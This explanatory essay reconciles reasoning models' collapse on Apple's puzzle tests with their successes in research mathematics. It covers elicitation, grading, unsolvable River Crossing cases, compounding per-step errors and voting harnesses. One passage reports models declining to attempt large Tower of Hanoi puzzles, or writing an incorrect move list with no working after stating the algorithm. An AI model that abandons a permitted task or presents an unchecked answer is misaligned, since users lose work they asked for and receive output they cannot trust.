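# Reconciling AI's failures on puzzles with its successes in mathematics

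## Two reports that seemed to contradict each other

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to predict what comes next in a passage by training on an enormous amount of text. ChatGPT and its rivals run on such models. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Researchers test reasoning models mostly on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, where they can check the answers, and the results have been hard to reconcile. These models have solved problems that would take a specialist days, but have failed at puzzles that a patient child can do. Two reports from June 2025 made the contrast famous.

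One report, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), came from researchers at Apple. It tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle that the researchers could make larger step by step. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a resting place and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models handled small versions well, but past a certain size their success rate fell to almost nothing, which the team called accuracy collapse.

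The other report was a Scientific American article, *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Thirty mathematicians had met in Berkeley, California, for a weekend in May to write problems that o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could not solve. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia, one of the meeting's leaders, watched it solve what he considered a good PhD-level problem in about ten minutes. He told the magazine that some of his colleagues were saying such models were "approaching mathematical genius". The group still found ten questions that o4-mini could not solve.

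### What readers took from them

The Apple paper spread fast among people who already doubted the technology. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* quoted a widely shared claim that Apple had "just proved" that these models "don't actually reason at all" and only memorize patterns. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called the paper "pretty devastating" in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, though he granted that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. But Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School wrote that the conclusions were "being vastly overstated", as Tech Brew (2025) reported, and the software developer Simon Willison attributed the attention largely to the paper's title.

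The Berkeley story suggested the opposite. That month, Live Science published both *Cutting-edge AI models from OpenAI and DeepSeek undergo 'complete collapse'* and *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*. In *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update*, a participant's account written with help from several colleagues, Asok (2025) described the mathematicians as impressed by the models but complained that the press had sometimes exaggerated, for instance by suggesting that the models were "better" than professionals.

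In *Is AI smarter than we are or stupider than we are?*, the journalist Mathew Ingram compared the two reports and concluded that both were right. He reasoned that mathematics suits a computer because it follows fixed rules, while moving blocks between pegs or people across a river takes a grasp of the physical world. The point about the physical world is much weaker than the rest of his answer, because the models didn't have to move any blocks. They received the Tower of Hanoi as a few lines of text with three exact rules, and had to answer with a list of numbers. That task is at least as rule-bound as anything the mathematicians wrote in Berkeley, so the difference in results must have another explanation.

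Newer models have long since overtaken the ones in both reports. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that in July 2025 o4-mini still had the best score, 6.3%, on the finished set of problems that the Berkeley meeting helped to complete. Epoch AI, the nonprofit that organized the meeting, lists a score of 19% for Google's later Gemini 3 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In April 2026 Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted the mathematician Terence Tao on the prospect of solving "thousands of problems at once". AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, so neither report is now needed to show whether AI can do serious mathematics.

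Later models, however, still produced mixed results. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, in a passage reproduced by barnoldlaw (2026) in *AI Safety*, noted gold-medal performance on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The same paragraph called AI performance "jagged" because leading systems still failed at some seemingly simple tasks. So the useful question about the two reports is how to interpret such mixed results, and it will come up again with every new model.

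### The terms

Language models read and write text in tokens, each about a short word or part of one. A token budget is the most tokens a model may use on a task, counting both its working and its answer. In the Apple study, the limit was 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models. A reasoning model does its working in writing, so it has to stop when it reaches the limit, even if it was on the right track.

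A harness is software around a model that gives it tools, repeats attempts, checks drafts or combines several models. Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that testing an "agent" always means testing the harness and the model together. Two laboratories can therefore report different scores for the same model without either being wrong. For example, OpenAI and Epoch AI report different scores for OpenAI's models on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard unpublished problems. Epoch AI lists a stronger harness, more computing power and a different selection of problems as possible causes.

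Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A contaminated model may score well and understand little. Both groups worried about this in 2025. The mathematicians in Berkeley agreed to discuss their problems only over the messaging app Signal, for fear that ordinary e-mail might end up in some model's training data. A leak would have made the successes there less impressive. Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles partly because published mathematics tests leak into training data, but they acknowledged that standard programs for solving their puzzles had probably been in the training data too, which makes the failures more surprising.

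Elicitation covers everything done to get a system's best performance, including prompts, tools, time, repeated attempts and human help. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reprints in full a comparison Tao made in July 2025. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, each student works alone with pen and paper and has four and a half hours a day to solve three problems. Tao imagined a team leader who allows several days for each problem, rewords the questions, hands out textbooks and computer algebra software, has all six students work together, and steers them away from dead ends. The leader might also submit only the best of six solutions, or quietly withdraw the team if none is any good. The students would still have written every solution themselves, but a team that might not reliably reach bronze under exam rules could, Tao argued, reliably reach gold under some of these changes.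 He concluded that AI capability is not "a singular quantity" and can vary by orders of magnitude with the resources, the assistance and the way people report the results.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* illustrates the idea with people. It describes a contest at MIT in which eight teams worked on 23 problems. The average team solved 19% of the problems, while 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. The model o4-mini scored 22% with one attempt at each problem, so it beat the average team but not the eight teams combined.

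The opposite measure is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which Anthropic writes as pass^k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

If p is 75%, a model given three attempts at a problem has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and a 42% chance of succeeding all three times. An average over many problems also doesn't show how success varies between them. A model that scores 50% on first attempts might have a 50% chance on every problem, or it might always solve half of the problems and never solve the rest. Ten attempts at each problem would separate the two cases, since pass@10 would rise to nearly 100% in the first and stay at 50% in the second.

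### Existence claims and reliability claims

If o4-mini solved Ono's problem, then a system existed in May 2025 that could solve that problem in that setting. One success is enough to establish this, and no number of failures elsewhere can refute it. But one success doesn't show how often o4-mini would solve the problem if Ono asked again, or how it would do on his next problem.

"It fails at this size every time, under those conditions" is a claim about reliability, and it needs repeated trials. Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 per model at each puzzle size. That is enough to show that success is rare, but not that it is impossible, because a model that succeeds on 11% of its attempts would still fail all 25 trials about one time in twenty. A system can also be regular without being reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines *outcome consistency* as whether a system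 consistently succeeds or fails when it repeats a task, so a system that fails every time is perfectly consistent.

The existence claim is that p is above zero, and the reliability claim is that p is zero or close to it. The two can conflict only if p refers to the same system, task, conditions and standard of success in both. Even then, a single success refutes only the strict claim that the system *never* succeeds, and is compatible with the claim that it hardly ever does.

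The two reports of June 2025 differ on all four counts.

| | Apple's puzzles | The Berkeley meeting |
|---|---|---|
| System | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini | o4-mini |
| Task | Four familiar puzzles, in growing sizes | New problems in research-level mathematics |
| Conditions | No tools; 25 trials per size | Web search and code; participants tried problems out and revised them |
| Standard of success | A full list of moves, every one of them legal, ending in the right position | One final answer, such as a large integer |

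So both reports could be true. But that explains little about puzzles and mathematics if the results differ only because the groups tested different models. Perhaps o4-mini was better and would have solved the Tower of Hanoi easily. Neither report rules that out, because neither group gave its test to the other group's models.

A better model in one report cannot fully explain the apparent contradiction, because o3-mini has a mixed record of its own. It was among the models whose accuracy collapsed in the Apple study. Yet *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former competitor in mathematics contests, gives its score on FrontierMath as 20% with eight tries at each problem and 32% with a tool for running Python code. OpenAI made these measurements without Epoch AI's involvement, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but they don't need to be exact to show that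 one model could solve a fair number of very hard mathematics problems and also break down on a children's puzzle. The essay's author also could not get o3-mini to solve a single recent Olympiad problem, although FrontierMath is supposed to be the harder test.

### Four things that move a result

If the model doesn't fully explain the conflicting results, the rest of the explanation must be how people set and marked the tests. Four factors explain most of the difference, and each can turn a success into a failure or the reverse.

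Task wording is the easiest to overlook. A mathematician can usually restate a geometry problem as an algebra problem without losing anything. According to Asok, participants in Berkeley found that restating a problem this way could change the model's response, even though the mathematics was the same. Success or failure on one wording is therefore weak evidence of how well the model handles the underlying problem.

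The two reports differ most visibly in elicitation. Shojaee and colleagues deliberately barred tools. They compared their study to an exam in which students must integrate by hand. Software would produce the answers at once, but the teacher already has them and wants to see what the students understand. That is a fair test, but its result describes a model working without aids, whereas o4-mini spent its first two minutes on Ono's problem going through the related literature. Differences in elicitation also make later scores hard to compare. Epoch AI multiplied its token budget by ten in November 2025 after noticing that models were increasingly running into the limit, so a rise in scores across that date may reflect the larger budget as well as better models.

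What a success rate measures depends on how the problems were chosen. The Apple team made its puzzles larger until the models failed, and any solver with limits will fail at some size. In Berkeley, the mathematicians were looking for problems that o4-mini could not solve, with a reward of $7,500 for each one. Newspapers mostly reported the surprise at how long it took to find them. People built the finished set to defeat models like o4-mini, so the 6.3% it later scored there is no more representative of its performance in mathematics than Ono's anecdote was, although the score seems to contradict the headlines.

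The two cases were graded in nearly opposite ways. A Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes at least 255 moves, and Apple's checking program failed a list for one illegal move anywhere in it. In Berkeley, each problem needed a single answer that a computer could check, and the working did not count. Asok described correct answers that the model had reached by solving a much simpler related problem, a method for which an examiner would give no marks. The tests can also be faulty. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026 to deal with errors in 42% of the problems, as its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) records. Anthropic advises its engineers that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the most likely cause is a broken task.

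## Apple's puzzle study and its critics

The Apple study contained a broken task, and its critics suspected there were others. The exact tasks the researchers gave the models determine how much of the accuracy collapse these objections can explain.

Shojaee and colleagues began with mathematics tests. They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and allowed both the same number of tokens. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, the reasoning models led on the 2024 edition and by more on the 2025 edition. This may be because longer reasoning helps on harder problems. But people had scored higher on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower, which suggests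 that some of the 2024 problems had leaked into the models' training data. The team could not separate these explanations with published tests, so it turned to puzzles.

### The four puzzles

The number of moves grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move N disks, the solver has to move the N − 1 smaller ones to the spare peg, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. So if N disks take M(N) moves, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so M(N) = 2^N − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

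In Checker Jumping, N red checkers start at the left of a row and N blue ones at the right, with one empty cell between them, and the two colors have to swap places. Red checkers move only right and blue ones only left, either sliding into the empty cell or jumping into it over a single checker of the other color. Each of the 2N checkers has to travel N + 1 cells, for a total of 2N(N + 1). Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps of two cells each. That leaves 2N cells for slides of one cell each, so the puzzle takes N² + 2N moves, or (N + 1)² − 1. Four checkers of each color need 24 moves.

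River Crossing is an old puzzle that most people know as the jealous husbands or the missionaries and cannibals. In Apple's version, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a boat that cannot cross empty. The boat holds two people in puzzles with two or three pairs, and three people in larger ones. No actor may be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The puzzle with three pairs takes at least 11 crossings.

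Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and an empty space for a third. The solver may move only the top block of a stack, and must combine all the blocks into one stack that alternates between blocks from the original two. The number of moves needed grows roughly in proportion to N.

The prompt gave the rules, a small worked example and the starting position, and asked for the full list of moves. For the Tower of Hanoi, each move was three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. The prompt also included an instruction to list the complete moves whenever the models explored a possible solution in their working, which later misled some critics. The checking program did not allow illegal moves but accepted a list that was longer than necessary. The team left out answers that ignored the required format.

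### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero, though the reasoning models' scores fell to zero at a slightly larger puzzle size.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. The reasoning models began to fail at seven and eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. The models failed on other puzzles with much shorter solutions, including Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color and River Crossing with three pairs.

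As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more working. Near the point of collapse they wrote less, even though they seemed to need more and most attempts were far below the token limit. The drop was sharpest in o3-mini and less marked in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues called this counterintuitive and took it as a sign of a basic limit in how such models scale.

They also checked every candidate solution in Claude's reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early, then went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the right solution tended to come after many wrong ones. With eight or more disks, almost none of the candidates were right.

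The team was most surprised that accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes even when the prompt supplied the method. For the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the researchers added an algorithm in pseudocode, a plain-language outline of a program. They expected this to help a great deal, since following a method should take much less computation than inventing one.

This result is striking for the Tower of Hanoi, because the pseudocode is the standard method and never makes a wrong move. The Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence, because its pseudocode tries each legal move in turn and backs out of dead ends. A model that followed it faithfully would still have to search for the solution, working through many more moves than the 24 in the final list. The researchers added Checker Jumping to answer the objection that models have already memorized the Tower of Hanoi algorithm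 and so gain nothing from seeing it again. But a brute-force search does little to answer that objection, because it isn't much of a hint.

The team recorded where each list of moves first went wrong. With ten disks, Claude typically made about 100 correct moves before its first error. With three pairs in River Crossing, it went wrong at around the fourth move. Size didn't predict the point of failure even within one puzzle, since with 12 disks the first error came before move 50.

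### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known reply appeared within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the collapse mostly reflected the design of the experiments. He credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and listed it as first author until the preprint server's rules required him to remove it. He said he supplied the main idea, ran the experiments and spotted the mistake in River Crossing.

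Lawsen later explained, in an account quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, that he had intended his paper as "obvious satire". He said he realized he had "messed up" when a researcher told him that conference submissions of about this quality were common. The Decoder reported that he called the paper a joke filled with errors, and Marcus used this to dismiss the paper in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*.

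Lawsen's paper was a joke, but Kellogg pointed out that it had found real problems. It also had a serious error. In the first version, Lawsen assumed that a model had to write out the whole list of moves again at every step of its working, as the prompt seemed to demand. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a model would reach the 64,000-token limit at six or seven disks, almost exactly where the collapse began. But readers pointed out that on large puzzles the models went straight to the final list. After Lawsen corrected the calculation, the token limit no longer matched the point where the collapse began.

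### Whether the models ran out of room

In the corrected version, each move takes about ten tokens, so a solution for eight disks takes about 2,550, or 4% of the budget. The budget has room for the roughly 41,000 tokens needed for 12 disks, but not the roughly 82,000 needed for 13. Lawsen puts the limit at 12 to 13 disks. Shojaee and colleagues originally tested larger towers, but removed everything above 12 disks from the revised paper. The token limit therefore made the largest tests meaningless, but it cannot explain failure at eight disks.

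In his revised argument, Lawsen argued that the models choose to stop early. He cited a replication posted on Twitter in which a model stopped with the words "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawrence Chan saw similar behavior when he reran the Tower of Hanoi experiment for his essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens to do by hand, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote an incorrect list with no working. Claude Opus 4, in its chat app, regularly refused to try. Chan considered this good judgment, and thought it fully explained why the working got shorter on large puzzles.

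Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move comes far too early, typically 40 to 50 moves into a list of 255 with eight disks. This counts against the idea that models write a correct list and then stop, since such a list would contain no wrong move. But a model that skips the working and hastily writes a long list will also go wrong early, so the reply does little to answer Chan's observation. At nine disks and above, then, some of Apple's failures may show only that Claude did not seriously attempt the task.

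That leaves the failures at seven and eight disks to explain, which is below the size at which Chan saw Claude give up. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, a study from October 2025, also provides evidence against the idea that models fail because they run out of room for their answers. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on the Tower of Hanoi, and none of their answers was truncated.

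The best evidence comes from a Spanish team that removed the need for long answers. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's reasoning model at the time, on the Tower of Hanoi with three to ten disks and ten trials at each size. Each request asked for only a fixed number of moves, and a new request then continued from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

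The amount of working per request also fell at that point, even though each request required no more moves than before. Chan's explanation does not easily account for this. If the working shrank only because the model was avoiding a huge list, it should not have shrunk when the list was short.

The Spanish team also had two copies of the model take turns proposing the next few moves. This did worse, and started to have trouble at only four disks. The two copies kept writing at length and mostly made legal moves, but they moved disks back and forth in loops without finishing the puzzle.

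Another suggested explanation was chance. A language model normally picks each token partly at random, and over thousands of tokens an unlucky pick becomes likely. Shojaee and colleagues reran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness turned off. On the Tower of Hanoi it did slightly worse, collapsing at eight disks instead of nine. The difference was larger in Blocks World, where the model solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles with randomness and collapsed without it. Random picks were therefore not the main cause, although a model can still make mistakes without them.

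These results are consistent with a collapse at around eight disks in the models of mid-2025, and they rule out a simple shortage of tokens as the cause. Ten trials on one model are too few to determine the exact size at which Gemini failed, but the results agree well with Apple's, considering that the two teams used different models and prompted them differently.

### River crossings with no solution

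River Crossing had a much more serious flaw, because some of its puzzles had no solution. The puzzle can be solved for at most three pairs with a boat that holds two people, and at most five pairs with a boat that holds three. Apple's main text says the boat held three in every puzzle with more than three pairs, but the original experiments went beyond five pairs. Lawsen pointed out that the models had been given a score of zero for failing to solve these impossible puzzles.

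At first it was unclear whether the study had included unsolvable puzzles. A reader of Chan's essay noticed that Apple's appendix specified a boat for three only for puzzles with up to five pairs, and Chan conceded that the team might have used a larger boat for the rest. In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped every puzzle with six or more pairs. They wrote that these puzzles call for a boat for four, which changes their structure and makes them less suitable for testing planning. This explanation understates the problem, since the puzzles have no solution with a boat for three.

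They also argued that the correction hardly matters, because most of the models had already collapsed at three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings. This is true of the models they tested, with the prompt they used. But Chan found that models did much better on three pairs when he used one of the puzzle's traditional names instead of actors and agents. Sometimes the models gave the right answer even though their working had not led to it. Chan suspected that the models had memorized a solution, and thought this was the best argument in the Apple paper's favor.

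Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on puzzles that have a solution, using Apple's prompts with small changes. The model had little trouble when the boat held two, a version that is solvable only with three pairs or fewer. So the early failure that Apple relied on in its reply did not extend to another reasoning model of the same year.

Gemini also solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, but the team used a boat for four, which makes the puzzle easier. Two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, so each round trip gets one more pair across. Everyone stays with their own agent, so the rule about other people's agents is never broken. A hundred pairs need 197 crossings this way. With a boat for three, two full pairs cannot travel together, so the solver has to split pairs up without breaking the rule.

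The 100-pair result is still useful because it shows that the length of the answer alone doesn't explain Gemini's trouble with the Tower of Hanoi. When the pattern was simple enough, Gemini listed nearly 200 crossings without a mistake, which is not many fewer than the 255 moves for eight disks.

The hardest puzzles for Gemini were those with four or five pairs and a boat for three. It used the most tokens and succeeded least often on these, and it did worst with five pairs. The Spanish team attributes this to the puzzles being close to the point where solutions disappear, so that there are few ways to succeed and almost any mistake leads to failure. The team confusingly describes puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three as having more solutions, when by its own rule they have none. But the general idea is plausible, and it fits the results for the boat for four.

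The models made 100 correct moves on the Tower of Hanoi but only about four on River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles, so the models had seen less of them in training. Chan replied that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia. Chan offered a simpler explanation, which is that a short rule gives each move on the Tower of Hanoi, while River Crossing requires a search through many possible crossings, most of which don't lead to a solution. Lawsen made the same point about Blocks World. The number of moves shows how much a solver has to write but is a poor guide to how hard each move is to find.

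The Apple team accepts that sizes cannot be compared between puzzles, and says it varied size only to track each model's performance within a single puzzle. This works well for the Tower of Hanoi but not for River Crossing, because the boat goes from two seats to three partway through the range of sizes. Five pairs with a three-seat boat can be much harder than 100 pairs with a four-seat boat.

Blocks World had a smaller flaw. According to Lawsen, the prompt asked for the shortest list of moves, while the checking program accepted any list that worked. A good solution to this kind of puzzle can be found quickly, but finding the shortest one can take an enormous search. A model that took the instruction literally would therefore have attempted a far harder task than the one it was marked on. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum", though it still describes the goal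 of the puzzle as using the fewest moves. Nobody has shown how much the mismatch affected the scores.

### Programs and tools

Lawsen also gave several models the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks and asked them to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution, rather than list the moves themselves. The solution takes 32,767 moves, and listing them all would far exceed Apple's token limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 all did very well, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gave no success rates, and said he could not afford enough trials for a solid statistical result.

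The result is easy to believe despite the small sample. The program is only a few lines long and is a standard exercise for beginners, so the models had almost certainly seen it many times. To move N disks, it calls itself to move N − 1 disks out of the way, moves the largest, and calls itself again. The models' success shows that they could produce the right method on request, but not that they could have worked it out themselves or could carry it out by hand.

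Chan suggested that supplying the algorithm made no difference because the models already knew it and had trouble carrying it out for hundreds of steps. On this reading, Apple's most surprising result is what one should expect, just as a person who knows how to do long multiplication doesn't get better at multiplying 13-digit numbers by rereading the instructions.

Shojaee and colleagues defended their ban on tools by comparing it to making students integrate by hand. They also cited the Chinese room, philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. In their view, a model that runs a program for the Tower of Hanoi may likewise get the right answer without understanding the puzzle. They wrote that tools would become interesting for problems where nobody knows the program yet and the model has to devise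 it.

The exam comparison is a good defense of the ban, since a model that copies out a famous program hasn't demonstrated much. But the team also asked how a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code or coordinate tools. Lawsen's test provides a small counterexample, because the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet that failed to list the moves for eight disks could write a program that lists them for 15. Carrying out a program's steps is a different skill from writing the program, and a poor guide to whether a model can write one correctly.

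Chan himself saw no reason to assess the model alone, because people use models inside products such as ChatGPT, which can run code. He added that he almost certainly couldn't write out 1,023 moves without an error either, and would write a script instead. Testing the whole product is a sensible way to judge whether an AI system is useful, but that doesn't make Apple's measurement wrong.

### The same puzzles in 2026

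Later models still collapse, but on harder puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on nine kinds of puzzle. Three came from Apple's study: the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. They graded the answers as strictly as Apple had.

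On the Tower of Hanoi, all six models were reliable on the two easiest levels, but by the fourth level only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had not collapsed. Checker Jumping was harder. Several models collapsed at the second level, and GPT-5 Pro lasted longest, but no model was reliable at the hardest level. On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro remained stable throughout, while the other four often collapsed from the second level onward. But the team used the familiar jealous-husbands rule for this puzzle, which may have helped its models, as it helped Chan's.

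The study grades difficulty in levels rather than in disks or pairs, so it is hard to say how far the newer models have moved beyond those Apple tested. It shows more clearly how uneven they are, since a model's rank on one puzzle was a poor guide to its rank on another. GPT-5 Pro had the best overall record, with about 80% of its attempts correct, yet it collapsed on a Tower of Hanoi level that DeepSeek V3.2 could solve.

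*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), a study from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, reports results for Checker Jumping at exact puzzle sizes. The prompt included a proper strategy, with rules for recognizing positions from which the puzzle can no longer be solved. Pushkin and Abbé barred outside tools but asked the model for only one move per request. One of the models was o4-mini, which had impressed the mathematicians in Berkeley. At low reasoning effort, it solved 14% of the puzzles with 11 checkers of each color and none with 12.

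GPT-5.2, also on low effort, solved 36% of the puzzles with 14 checkers of each color and none with 15. The researchers then added a harness that had the model give several moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, and chose among the results by vote. With this help, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each color and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves, whereas the models Apple tested had collapsed at four.

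The comparison favors the newer models, since they had both a strategy and a harness. They also used far more tokens, averaging about 43.5 million per solution at 17 checkers of each color, some 680 times the budget in the original study. But the harness ran no program that solved the puzzle, and the moves still came from the model, so a collapse under one set of conditions does not imply a collapse under all of them. Both 2026 studies date from the spring and do not cover the strongest models of late 2026.

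Utsho and colleagues nevertheless draw a conclusion much like the one that made the Apple paper famous. They reason that a model with a real algorithm would get gradually worse as puzzles grow, so an abrupt collapse points to shallow pattern matching. But their own formula undermines this argument, because if each step succeeds with a fixed probability, the chance of a perfect list falls steeply as the list gets longer, even for a solver that uses the right method and makes only occasional mistakes.

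## Why long sequences of easy steps fail

A solver that gets 999 moves out of 1,000 right will usually fail the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, because the solution takes 1,023 moves and a single illegal one spoils it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used this arithmetic to explain how language models can solve hard problems but fail at simple tasks when those tasks are made longer.

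One explanation separates planning, which is working out which steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying them out. On this account, the models in the Apple study knew how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but couldn't carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

### A task with nothing to plan

To test execution alone, the researchers designed a task that gives the model both the plan and the necessary knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, it gets one or more of these words and must reply with the running total. In one example, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" −31, so the correct reply to the pair is 57. If "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) come next, the total falls to −39. The dictionary provides the knowledge, and the words in each turn determine which numbers to add.

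The team first tested two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, without letting them write out any working. All but the smallest got the first word right almost every time. But even with only one word per turn, the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

When tested separately on the two parts of the step, looking up a value and adding two numbers, the models were almost perfect. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The errors therefore seem to come from keeping track of a changing total while doing something else.

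### How small errors compound

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what came before, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Two steps in a row then succeed with probability p × p, and t steps with probability p^t. To find the length H at which the success rate has fallen to s, set p^H = s and take logarithms of both sides:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% | Chance of solving 8 disks (255 moves) | Chance of solving 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
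|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 97% | 90% |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. Progress can therefore appear to slow on short tests while it continues on long tasks, which is the illusion the paper's title refers to.

The success rate drops especially steeply on the Tower of Hanoi because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. At 99% accuracy per move, a solver would succeed 73% of the time with five disks, 53% with six, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and less than 1% with nine. DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate on eight disks corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move, which would give it a 3% chance on nine. At that rate, it would fail 25 trials in a row more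 than 40% of the time, so DeepSeek-R1's score of zero on nine disks is unsurprising.

Lawsen used the same formula in his reply to Apple, but counted tokens instead of moves. He calculated that an answer of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a ten-disk solution, has less than a 37% chance of being perfect if each token is right 99.99% of the time. At 99.9% per token, the chance is below 0.005%. Lawsen disagreed with researchers who have treated such figures as proof of a basic limit on language models, because the calculation assumes that a model cannot recognize and adapt to its own limits.

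### The effect of a model's own errors

The formula treats p as constant, but in the running-sum task p fell as the task went on. Possible causes were the conversation's growing length and the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

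Both reasons mattered. Even with a flawless record, the models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse they did, an effect the team calls self-conditioning. Larger models overcame only the problem of length. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which are many times the size of Qwen3-32B, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless record but still got worse after a faulty one. The researchers suggest that self-conditioning occurs because training rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a series of wrong totals is another wrong total.

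The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models wrote out their thinking before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers rather than likely text, or because the setup deleted their earlier thinking between turns. Telling the models to check their previous totals worked less well. It helped Gemma3 at first but filled the context window sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models often made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

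The team also gave models long lists of words in a single turn and found the longest list each model could total correctly at least 80% of the time. When the models couldn't write out their working, none managed more than six words. When they could, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors are independent, GPT-5 got about 99.99% of its steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95%, and that gap of about 0.04 percentage points would account for GPT-5 handling a list five times as long.

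### A million moves without a mistake

If small errors are the problem, catching them at each step should solve it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Its harness, MAKER, ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model.

MAKER makes a new request for every move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The model never receives the rest of the history, so a long record of earlier mistakes can't influence it. MAKER repeats each request until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. It also discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these tend to be wrong. About 0.1% of short answers were wrong, compared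 with about 10% of those longer than 700 tokens.

In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. The right answer then wins a vote with a required lead of k with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

If p is 99.9% and k is 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves. A run of a million moves then has about a 99.9% chance of being error-free, compared with almost zero without voting. Longer tasks need only slightly more votes, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

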